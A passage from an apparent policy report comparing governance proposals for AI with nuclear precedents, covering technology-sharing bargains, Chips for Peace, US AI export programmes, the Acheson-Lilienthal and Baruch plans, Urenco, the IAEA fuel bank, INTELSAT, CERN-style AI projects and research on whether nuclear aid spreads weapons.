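Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard does any research, both race from then on. If both keep to the bargain, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets discoveries without having to do the research. Both also suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

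Whether the states keep the bargain depends on the gap. The main example uses a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that a payoff in the next period is worth 95 percent as much as the same payoff now. Research leads to a discovery 40 percent of the time, and one new discovery in ten is transformative. A discovery brings in 0.9 per period, or 0.45 for each state once both have it. A state's research causes accidents that reduce each side's payoff by an average of 0.25 per period. The winner of the race gains 1 per period and the other state loses 4.

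| Leader's advantage | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's choice | Leader's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | About 35% | Break the bargain | Keep it | Race |
| 2 discoveries | About 24% | Keep it | Keep it | Bargain holds |
| 3 discoveries | About 17% | Keep it | Break the bargain | Race |

The choices come from Stafford and Trager, and the percentages follow from the discovery rates in the example. With a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. With a gap of two, it would rather be given discoveries than run an expensive race it would probably lose. With a gap of three or more, it would still accept the bargain, but the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share.

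If the leader keeps a discovery to itself, it avoids losing 0.45 per period forever, which is worth about 8.6 today. It will share the discovery only if it would lose more than that from a race. Without a bargain, the laggard would race however far behind it was. Even an old discovery would be worth about 8.6 to it, so a 40 percent chance of one is worth about 3.4, more than the 1.25 it would lose through research and accidents.

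Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1, the laggard accepts at any gap, but the leader has so little to fear from a race that it never shares. They also find that no bargain is necessary when ordinary discoveries bring in little income and the laggard is far enough behind, because the laggard then gives up on its own.

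### Why sharing can work where payment fails

A deal in which the leader simply pays the laggard to stay out of the race would unravel. If the laggard stops research while the leader goes on making discoveries, the laggard eventually falls too far behind to start racing again, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and would resume the race shortly before the payments ended. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so neither side has a reason to enter the deal.

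A single large upfront payment does not solve the problem, since the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Sharing avoids this because each transfer keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, which makes the leader's promise believable.

Stafford and Trager find that payment and sharing both work in some cases, and only payment works in others. Sharing has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. Fast progress lets the laggard predict when the payments will end, but under sharing, it does not change the gap between the laggard and the leader.

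This distinction matters for hosted access to AI, which Stafford and Trager mention only in passing as another way to compensate a laggard. Hosted access has the same weakness as payment, because a country that has used a foreign model for ten years may be no better able to build its own when the provider cuts it off. This limit makes hosted access safe for the supplier, but it also makes the supplier's promise less believable.

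### Secret cheating and what the model leaves out

Stafford and Trager also test what happens when one side can cheat in secret. In one version, the laggard can do hidden research that the leader detects only if an accident happens. Some bargains collapse, but others survive because secret research is still expensive and the laggard already gets the leader's discoveries free. In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but a leader that has had bad luck may have nothing to share when a transfer is due, and the laggard will treat that as cheating.

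The model leaves out a good deal. It has only two states, so the laggard cannot get the technology from anyone else, whereas Saudi Arabia can turn to other suppliers for reactors. Neither state can attack or sabotage the other. Both can count discoveries, which nobody can do with real AI research, although Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader could instead share everything it had found up to an agreed date. They also assume that a shared discovery carries no risk of accidents because the leader has already tested it, but they ignore the risk that the laggard or a thief will use it to do harm.

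The hardest assumption to accept is that sharing stops when the leader reaches transformative AI, and the laggard then permanently suffers the consequences of losing. In the example, the laggard accepts this because the alternative is a race it would probably lose. A real government might refuse to let a rival gain a permanent advantage, even if its own chances of winning were poor.

Stafford and Trager use the NPT as their historical case. In their account, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share civil technology because several countries were close to building a bomb, and most other countries accepted because they were not close enough to refuse. They acknowledge an objection from the historian Dane Swango, who argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons and was willing to help some states outside the treaty.

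Swango's objection weakens the claim that suppliers intended an exchange in 1968. But the promise of technology may still have attracted members, since states without nuclear weapons had pressed for the article on peaceful use. The treaty's members also had reasons for restraint that a laggard in the model lacks. They gave up nuclear weapons partly because their neighbours did, and some had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. In the model, technology has to provide the whole incentive.

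### "Chips for Peace"

The closest AI counterpart to Eisenhower's plan comes from O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies use their control of advanced chips to found an international agreement. Its members would make three commitments:

- They would regulate frontier AI at home, under common standards aimed at preventing catastrophes.
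- They would share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with poorer members.
- They would stop non-members from developing or obtaining high-risk systems, through export controls on chips and cloud computing and through protection of model weights.

Each commitment supports the others. Sharing compensates countries for the cost of regulation. Export controls prevent countries that don't join from building dangerous systems outside the rules. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

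O'Keefe would leave regulation to national governments because he doubts they would let an international body govern their AI companies directly. An international organisation would set the standards, and its experts and other members would check compliance. The rules would apply only to models whose abilities posed a risk to global security. Governments could find the companies that might be building such models by monitoring the largest users of cloud computing.

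Recipients would help choose what they received from options including subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power reserved for running them, training and cash. O'Keefe wants the offer to be generous, partly because many developing countries think the IAEA's programmes have fallen short and partly because China may offer help with fewer conditions.

He also identifies the main danger, that a country could accept chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Benefits therefore have to be useful to the recipient but of little use to a country that has broken its promise. Cash and hosted models meet the second requirement better than the first, because they are easy to stop but do little to reduce a country's dependence.

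The plan assumes that governments can verify how others use AI chips, and O'Keefe concedes that nobody yet knows how to do this at an acceptable cost. He expects it to work best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that builds frontier systems for its own military would have to police itself. The plan also has little political support in Washington, where the administration rejects global governance of AI.

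### What a supplier of AI could share

Some kinds of help with AI give the supplier more leverage over the recipient than others. A 2025 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, divides benefit sharing into three approaches (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*). The right-hand column below describes each as part of an exchange.

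| What the supplier shares | Examples | If the recipient breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for developing AI | Chips, data, training methods, skilled staff | The supplier can stop deliveries, but the recipient keeps what it has |
| Access to AI systems | Hosted models, applications, open-weight models | The supplier can cut off hosted models but cannot recall published weights |
| Financial proceeds | A share of company profits or tax revenue | The supplier can stop paying |

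Dennis and colleagues give several reasons for sharing the benefits of AI, including economic development and technological independence. Another is that a leading state could offer these benefits on the condition that other countries follow safety standards. Countries gain collectively from such standards, but each may be tempted to ignore them to help its own AI industry. Conditional access would give each country a reason to comply.

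The report identifies five difficulties with benefit sharing. It may be:

- redundant, if the market spreads the benefits quickly anyway;
- politically unworkable, because the main actors have competing interests;
- dangerous, if it spreads harmful abilities or makes a race more intense;
- limited by the strategic aims of leading states, which may not want to part with chips or access;
- a means of coercion, if powerful states use it to force policies on weaker ones.

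Exchanging access for restraint is especially hard when other countries already have that access. Dennis and colleagues observe that people in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A government will not accept inspection in return for something its citizens can buy with a credit card. The supplier has to offer more than the market does, such as a large subsidy, or first restrict something that other countries want.

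In Stafford and Trager's example, sharing too much can intensify the race. If sharing cuts the leader's advantage from two discoveries to one, a laggard that was willing to cooperate will start racing. The amount shared therefore matters as much as the decision to share.

Exchange is hard to separate from coercion, since any conditional offer puts pressure on a country that needs the benefit. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country may plan around promised benefits and become more vulnerable if the supplier withdraws them. Long contracts and published conditions would reduce this risk. But a supplier that can't easily withdraw a benefit is less able to use it to enforce the recipient's promise.

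### The American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

The United States now offers AI technology to partners mainly in return for alignment against China. The Biden administration's diffusion rule came closer to exchanging access for restraint, because it doubled a country's chip allowance if its government signed an agreement with the United States.

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. The Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose complete packages for particular countries or regions. A package includes chips and data-centre equipment, systems for handling data, AI models, cybersecurity and applications for fields such as education, health care and farming. The government can support chosen packages with loans, loan guarantees, insurance against political risk and technical help.

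Buyers receive a working system, possibly on better financial terms than the market would offer. The companies must follow American export controls, so buyers must accept restrictions on who may use the chips and where the chips may go. Buyers do not have to adopt safety standards for frontier models or limit their own research. The order's stated aim is to reduce the world's dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

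Pax Silica, a partnership led by the US State Department, covers the wider supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It began with a declaration in December 2025, whose early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain and Australia. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in the first two months of 2026. Partners can expect joint projects and investment. In return, they pledge to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from countries of concern and to rely less on suppliers that might exploit their dependence. The declaration is not binding and does not promise any partner a set quantity of chips.

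The Emirates' arrangement with the United States was more specific. In May 2025, when the two governments announced a very large AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, the Emirates agreed to bring their national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of chips. They also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. As in the Saudi nuclear agreement, the United States received both investment and commitments to restraint in return.

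Partners have no assurance that the terms will last. The November 2026 chip rules require licences for shipments to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions, although both had joined Pax Silica.

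## The case for common ownership

A supplier that trades access for restraint still owns the technology and can change the terms. Advocates of common ownership would give the most dangerous plants, such as enrichment plants that can make either reactor fuel or bomb material, to a body that no single government controls. If several governments owned a plant, none could easily use it to make bomb material without the others finding out, and none could cut off the others' fuel supply in a political quarrel.

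The plant would still be in some country, whose government could seize it. Joint ownership also exposes more people to the technology, and the owners have to agree on who votes, who pays and who may join. A state with a lead has little reason to give it up. States without the technology may suspect that the scheme is meant to keep it from them.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study international control. The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of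 Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

The consultants rejected the obvious plan, in which states would run their own nuclear industries, promise not to make bombs and admit inspectors. An inspector at a national uranium mine would have to work out what the government meant to do with the ore. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argues that a banned operation is far easier to spot than an unlawful purpose behind a permitted one. If only an international authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a warning, whatever its owner said about it. The consultants thought nobody could hide a bomb programme under this system, because it would need so many separate illegal steps, from mining the ore to building the bomb.

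They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would divide the work with states as follows:

| Activity | Who would run it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium mines, refineries and stockpiles | The Authority | No state could mine or stockpile for itself |
| Enrichment plants and large reactors that make plutonium | The Authority | Spread among countries |
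| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | Meant to keep it ahead of anyone trying to cheat |
| Small research reactors and reactors for making medical and industrial isotopes | States, under licence | Approved designs, leased fuel and light inspection |
| Power reactors | States, under licence, after some years | The same, with frequent visits and no openings for adding uranium or thorium |

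The Authority would do research and engineering as well as inspection, partly because the consultants doubted that a pure police force could attract good scientists. Its staff could visit a power station to give technical advice and notice anything suspicious while they were there. It could also choose mines and production methods that were easy to audit. Its geologists would still need the right to survey any region of any country.

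The line between owned and licensed plants depended on "denaturing", mixing nuclear fuel with another isotope to make it useless for explosives. The consultants admitted that a country with enough skill and equipment could reverse this. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call the hope placed in denaturing misguided in their history of these proposals, *International Control of Powerful Technology*. They report that other scientists criticised the idea soon after publication, as did General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project.

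Denaturing works fairly well for uranium, because only the Authority would have owned the enrichment plants needed to reverse it. It fails for plutonium, which can explode even when impure. Licensed reactors that used plutonium fuel would have needed much closer inspection than the plan provided.

The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages. It would first disclose enough for other governments to judge the plan. The Acheson committee thought this disclosure might save a well-equipped country up to a year on a five-year bomb programme. The United States would share most of the remaining science when the Authority was set up, then industrial know-how, and finally the design of the bomb. At some stage it would have to stop making bombs, but Barnard and colleagues did not say when. They also left open whether to destroy the existing bombs or give them to the United Nations.

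### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, to present an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan before presenting it in June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a very different proposal.

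| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The Authority runs them | Private industry runs them under licence or inspection | States keep them |
| The most dangerous plants | The Authority runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| American bombs | Production stops at an unspecified stage | Given up only after controls are working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
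| Violations | Left open | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Each state punishes offenders under its own law, and the veto remains |

Baruch made the veto his main issue, although Zaidi and Dafoe consider it strategically unimportant. Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann also objected at the time that if a great power broke the treaty and began building bombs, the others would be free to respond as they wished, and the only serious sanction would be the threat of war. Baruch had argued the point so forcefully to the American public that he had little room to compromise.

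The order of the steps mattered more. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, while the United States kept its bombs and most of its secrets. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its raw materials. Under the plan, it would have to reveal its progress and its materials first. The United States could then decide whether to continue, a power that Zaidi and Dafoe call a hidden American veto.

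### Why the Soviet Union refused

The Soviet Union would probably have refused a fairer plan too. Stalin had committed himself to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed any foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Gromyko's proposal would have disarmed the United States at once while leaving uranium and reactors under national control, and historians think Moscow put it forward for propaganda.

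American support was also weak. Many officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and most expected their monopoly to last for years. By mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating partly for propaganda. It kept making bombs throughout the negotiations and had more than 100 by 1949. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

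Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer policy and better diplomacy would not have saved international control. They argue that inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets, however the plan was drafted. They warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the Authority would have worked once it existed. It better shows how hard it is to create such a body when one state is ahead, because either that state has to surrender its lead before it can be sure of its rivals, or its rivals have to open up before it surrenders anything.

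### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

Governments later shared individual plants without giving up the right to own others. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to develop gas centrifuges together. Their company, Urenco, now enriches uranium in all three countries and the United States. The British and Dutch governments each own a third, and two German power companies own the rest. A joint committee, in which each of the three governments has a veto, supervises exports, secrecy and the transfer of technology.

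The arrangement gave West Germany an enrichment industry without a purely German plant, which would have alarmed its neighbours so soon after the war. It also let each government closely watch what the other two were doing.

But the partners shared designs as well as fuel, and this helped Pakistan get the bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor to the project in 1972. In 1974 he spent just over two weeks at the Almelo plant, where he translated German centrifuge documents into Dutch. He went home at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, which Pakistan used to build its enrichment programme. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not received a proper summons.

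The theft was partly a result of joint ownership, since the German documents were in the Netherlands only because the two countries were working together. Defenders of joint ownership can fairly blame lax Dutch security too, and spies have also stolen from national programmes, including the Manhattan Project. Joint owners can reduce the risk by sharing the output but not the designs.

### Eurodif

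France took this approach with Eurodif, which it founded in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Sweden soon left, and Iran acquired a 10 percent interest through a joint company with France. The Shah's government also lent about a billion dollars towards the plant, which ran at Tricastin in southern France from 1979 to 2012.

Eurodif's partners paid for a share of the plant and could buy a share of the enriched uranium. France alone held the technology and ran the machines. No partner could learn how to enrich uranium by investing, so Eurodif was a much safer model than Urenco for admitting new countries.

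Eurodif also left its partners dependent on France. After its 1979 revolution, Iran fell into a dispute with France over the fuel, and it has since cited Eurodif as proof that owning shares in a foreign plant does not guarantee supply. A partner that wants independence will therefore find this form of joint ownership the least attractive, even though it is the safest for the host.

### The IAEA's expert report of 2005

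As head of the IAEA, ElBaradei revived the idea of international fuel plants in 2003, when Iran's enrichment programme was becoming public. He asked a group of experts under Bruno Pellaud, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, to study the choices. Their report, which the IAEA circulated in February 2005 as INFCIRC/640, set out five approaches, running from minor changes in the market to a new international system:

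- Suppliers could offer long-term contracts with government backing, lease fuel or take back spent fuel.
- The IAEA could guarantee supplies, for instance by running a fuel bank.
- Owners of existing national plants could voluntarily turn them into multinational ones.
- Groups of states, especially neighbours, could build new plants together, with joint ownership or rights to the output.
- If nuclear power expanded greatly, states could create a fuel cycle with stronger multilateral control, organised by region or continent.

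The group judged these by whether they would reduce the spread of weapons and whether buyers could count on the fuel. These aims conflict. A buyer trusts a plant more if it stands on the buyer's territory and employs its engineers, but those engineers may learn enough to build a secret plant, and their government could expel its partners. The experts saw a benefit in having staff from several countries watch one another, but warned that multinational plants could spread know-how.

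Every approach was voluntary. The experts noted that a binding rule confining enrichment and reprocessing to multinational plants would change the scope of Article IV of the NPT. Many developing states feared such a change. They suspected that an optional fuel guarantee would become a reason to refuse them technology, while states that already had enrichment plants would keep them. Their suspicion was reasonable, since only a year earlier President Bush had proposed confining the technology to its existing owners.

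Russia went furthest towards a multinational plant. In 2007 it opened an International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk in Siberia with Kazakhstan. Armenia and Ukraine later bought shares of 10 percent each, leaving Russia with 70 percent. Like Eurodif's partners, they gained access to enriched uranium but not to the machines that produced it. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022, Ukraine's stake in a Russian plant did little to guarantee its supply.

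### The IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's fuel bank is the only one of these reserves that an international organisation owns outright. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative offered $50 million for it, using money from the investor Warren Buffett, on condition that governments contributed $100 million. The United States gave almost $50 million, the European Union up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. The total was meant to cover buying the fuel and running the bank for at least 20 years.

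The IAEA's Board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none. Six members abstained, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. To address the fears of developing states, the Board made clear that using the bank would not require a state to give up enrichment or any other right.

Kazakhstan hosts the stock at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen. Two deliveries in late 2019, from the French company Orano and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom, filled it with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. That is about enough for one full core of a large power reactor, or roughly three of its regular refuellings. The IAEA can release it only if:

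- a political or other exceptional disruption has cut off fuel for a power reactor, and the state cannot get it from the market or another government;
- the state has IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities;
- the agency's latest annual report found no diversion of its declared nuclear material;
- the Board has no safeguards breach by the state under consideration.

The buyer pays the market price in advance so that the agency can replace the stock. The buyer may not use the uranium for weapons, and needs the agency's agreement to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on.

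No state is known to have drawn on the bank. It may still be working, because a reserve can reassure buyers without being used and the commercial market has rarely failed to supply them. But its protection is narrow. The stock is solid uranium hexafluoride, so a manufacturer still has to turn it into fuel rods made for the particular reactor, and a hostile government could block that step. Most routes out of Kazakhstan cross Russia or China, although both have signed transit agreements. The conditions also exclude a state under investigation by the Board, which is the kind of state that suppliers are most likely to refuse.

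The bank is much less ambitious than Eisenhower's fuel pool, and it gained wide support partly because IAEA members kept their plants, their technology and their rights.

### INTELSAT

INTELSAT shows how a leading state can share ownership and still keep most of the control at first. The United States founded it with ten other countries in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. An American company, Comsat, initially held about 61 percent of the investment and managed the system for all the members.

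Votes on the main governing body depended on investment, which later depended on how much each member used the satellites. As other countries used the system more, the American share shrank. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped each member's vote at 40 percent and created an assembly in which every government had one vote. More than 100 countries eventually joined, and the members privatised the organisation in 2001.

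The United States gave up some control in return for foreign money, customers and ground stations, without which a global network was worth little. Poor countries got communications they could not have built alone. The Soviet Union stayed out for most of the Cold War and set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. This did no great harm, because two satellite networks can operate side by side. But for a technology that can produce weapons, a rival project outside the organisation would defeat much of the purpose of common ownership.

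### "International Monopoly" over AI

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, revive the 1946 idea for AI. They classify ways to govern a technology by who enforces the rules (professional bodies, states or international organisations) and by when they intervene (while developers build the technology, as it spreads or once people use it). Professional standards and national laws can handle many ordinary risks of AI, in their view, but fail when states are competing for military power. They consider three cooperative options for that case:

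| | Who would have the most advanced AI | What others would have to monitor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "NPT+" | A small club of powers, which would share the benefits with others | The movement of chips and technology between states | The club could go on racing, and the world would stay divided into haves and have-nots |
| "Verifiable Limits" | States and companies, within agreed caps | Computing and training inside every leading country | The great powers would have to accept intrusive inspection |
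| "International Monopoly" | One international body | Whether anyone else was gathering the necessary resources | The body, or whoever captured it, would have enormous power |

A fourth outcome, which needs no agreement, is that one state or company gets so far ahead that it dominates everyone else.

NPT+ is the easiest to create because it lets the great powers keep their advantages. Emery-Xu and colleagues think NPT+ would be enough if the danger levels off as the technology improves. This happened with nuclear weapons, because once a country could retaliate after any attack, more warheads added little. If each advance in AI tempts the leaders to take further risks, having fewer competitors would only delay a disaster.

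Verifiable Limits would restrain the leaders too, but the article finds no clear case of great powers accepting such limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention is not a clear case because its leading members already had nuclear weapons, and British officials thought biological weapons would add almost nothing to deterrence. Caps could also make a race worse by keeping the competitors close together.

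The case for giving one international body a monopoly on the largest AI training runs follows the reasoning behind the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a state's training run was safe or permitted, because no state would have the means to carry out a run that large. The body might control the supply of advanced chips, as the Authority would have controlled uranium, and track where they went. States and companies could still write code and analyse data. If larger projects kept improving faster than smaller ones, the body's lead might become so great that nobody would try to catch up.

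Emery-Xu and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. A group of states could capture the body and exclude others from its benefits, and countries of the Global South would hesitate to trust rich ones with so much power. Developers also keep finding ways to train models with fewer chips. If even modest AI could help a small group make biological weapons, controlling the most advanced systems would not be enough, and somebody would have to inspect everyone else too.

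Two safeguards against capture have been suggested. The major powers could each hold a digital key, so that no training run could start without the consent of all of them. The body could also put its data centres where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. The consultants of 1946 proposed spreading nuclear plants among countries for a similar reason, so that no state would have a great advantage if the arrangement broke down. But a model, unlike a plant, could be copied and moved off the site before an attack.

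The article does not choose among the three options, and it leaves the body's membership and voting rules to later work. It notes that private companies lead AI development, which may help because governments can regulate companies more easily than they can restrain each other. But a monopoly would have to absorb or close the leading projects in both the United States and China, and each government would give up companies it regards as a national strength.

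### Belfield's allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a joint project limited to the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies. The allies would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU states. The companies could include Nvidia, TSMC, ASML, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

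Cost is one reason to share ownership. Belfield estimated that a frontier training run around 2030 could need tens of millions of advanced chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Allies could contribute money, energy, researchers and the chip-making equipment that the United States lacks. Belfield also expects a project that includes several governments to be safer and less frightening to rivals, because a leader would struggle to prepare a surprise attack without the partners noticing. So far, however, American companies have financed ever larger data centres themselves, which weakens the argument from cost.

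The partnership would start with a pilot and grow with each generation of chips. If it went well, chipmakers would sell the partnership their newest chips first, and perhaps exclusively for a time. Private developers could join, build smaller models or wait for older chips. For a company that wanted to compete at the frontier, this would have much the same effect as a ban, though Belfield does not call it one.

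Access to the finished models could take two forms:

- The partnership could give users in member countries hosted access.
- The partnership could transfer the weights securely to a licensed company or public agency in each member country, which could adapt the model and offer it to local users.

Belfield compares the second arrangement, licensing, to a central enrichment plant that sends low-enriched fuel to national power stations. An international agency would check that licence holders did not copy the model's weights or train it to do dangerous things. Licensing would give members more independence than hosted access, but would also create a new target for thieves in every country that took part. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British physicist who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, as a warning for this kind of cooperation.

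Ownership would be common only in a limited sense. Belfield considers unanimous decisions, one vote per state and votes weighted by contribution, but thinks each could produce deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. More likely, the United States would decide and notify or consult the others, who could complain or leave. The data centres would be in the United States, under American security services. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid different amounts and received different levels of technology and places in the queue.

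Belfield ranks the partnership above a private or purely national project on five of seven qualities, including legitimacy and safety. The partnership ranks second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, and the score for legitimacy depends on who is asked. The partnership would exclude China because of the risk of espionage, but might show it evidence that no secret training run was under way. Belfield discusses the Global South mainly in a footnote, which calls for further research on its bargaining power.

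### "CERN for AI"

Many proposals for joint AI laboratories take their name from CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. European states founded it in 1954 because particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for any one of them. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council and contributes according to its national income. The founding convention bars CERN from military work and requires it to make its results generally available.

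Frontier AI fits those last two rules badly, because the results have military uses and publishing them would give them to everyone. Belfield rejects the CERN model for this reason. Others use the name for projects that differ greatly in what they would own:

- **Shared computing for Europe.** In February 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and compared the plan to CERN. In early 2026 EU governments changed the rules of their joint supercomputing organisation so that it could support them. Private consortia would build and run the sites with some public money.
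- **A network for scientists.** In November 2025 the Commission launched a pilot called RAISE, with €107 million, to give European researchers computing power, data and funding for AI in science.
- **A European frontier laboratory.** The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research institute, published a plan in January 2025 for a well-funded laboratory that would build trustworthy advanced AI. EU states would lead it, and trusted countries outside the EU could join.
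- **An American-led project on INTELSAT's model.** Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, suggested in 2025 that an international project to build human-level AI could give votes according to investment. The United States could then keep the leading role while others gained a real share.

The first two proposals would widen access within Europe but would not put dangerous capabilities under common control, because every other developer could continue. A European laboratory would add another competitor unless it also brought existing ones together. In the strictest proposal, from 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis described a multinational consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. The consortium comes closest to the Atomic Development Authority, and its founders would face the same problem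 of persuading those in the lead to stop first.

INTELSAT's rules would probably suit the United States better than CERN's equal votes, since the largest investor would start with the most control. They would suit poor countries less, because a country with no money to invest would have almost no voting power. A second assembly with one vote per government, like INTELSAT's, would let these countries express their views but give them little power over what the project built or who could use it.

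Whether China should join is harder to settle. If it joined, the project could end the main race, but American officials would fear for their secrets, as Soviet officials did when Baruch proposed to survey their uranium. If it stayed out, the members would share a lead over China, which would give China a strong reason to build a rival project.

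## Does peaceful nuclear assistance help states build weapons?

A supplier that sells reactors, exchanges them for promises or shares a plant with other governments risks helping a recipient make a bomb. Critics of nuclear sharing usually begin with India, which made its first nuclear explosive from plutonium produced in a reactor it received as aid. Political scientists have since compared many countries to find out whether India was typical, and they disagree.

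### India's 1974 explosion

In 1956 Canada agreed to build India the Cirus research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay, as part of its foreign aid, and the United States sold India about 21 tons of heavy water for it. India promised Canada to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and gave the United States a similar assurance about the heavy water. Neither promise was backed by international inspections. The reactor started up in 1960.

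Cirus ran on natural uranium, which India could mine and make into fuel itself, so the suppliers could not stop the reactor by withholding fuel. By the mid-1960s India had also built a reprocessing plant at Trombay, so it could produce and separate plutonium without any inspector present. India had a stronger motive for a bomb than in 1956, because it had lost a border war to China in 1962 and China had tested a nuclear weapon in 1964.

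In 1970 the United States told India that a nuclear explosion would breach the terms on which it had sold India heavy water. In 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira Gandhi that an explosion would force Canada to reconsider its nuclear cooperation. India did not accept that its promises ruled out a test. On 18 May 1974 it set off a device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The phrase was less strange then than it is now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested nuclear explosives for digging and mining. But such explosives could also destroy a city, and the 1956 agreements had not defined "peaceful".

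Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days and ended it in 1976. It left a power reactor in Rajasthan unfinished, and India completed it alone. The United States reacted more mildly and kept supplying enriched uranium to the American-built power station at Tarapur, after India promised not to use that fuel in explosives. American officials at first told Congress that India had not used American heavy water to make the plutonium, but withdrew the claim two years later. In 1978 Congress made nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. India refused, and France took over the fuel supply to Tarapur in the early 1980s. By then the main exporters had formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

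India's case proves that a government can turn civil nuclear help into a nuclear explosive. It is weaker evidence that the help was decisive, because India had a strong scientific establishment and might have built a similar reactor later without Canada. India also relied on supplies that were not subject to inspection, which the suppliers' guidelines no longer allow.

### Cooperation agreements and IAEA aid

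Four statistical studies dominate the debate, and each examines a different kind of help. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) covers civil cooperation agreements between governments. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) covers sensitive assistance, which includes enrichment and reprocessing technology and bomb designs. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) covers the IAEA's technical aid, and *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) covers power reactors.

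| Study | Help measured | Outcome measured | Result for states with the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civil cooperation agreements | Pursuing and acquiring weapons | More likely to do both |
| Kroenig | Sensitive assistance | Acquiring weapons | More likely |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical aid | Pursuing weapons | More likely, if the aid concerned the fuel cycle |
| Miller | Power reactors, running or under construction | Pursuing and acquiring weapons | No significant difference |

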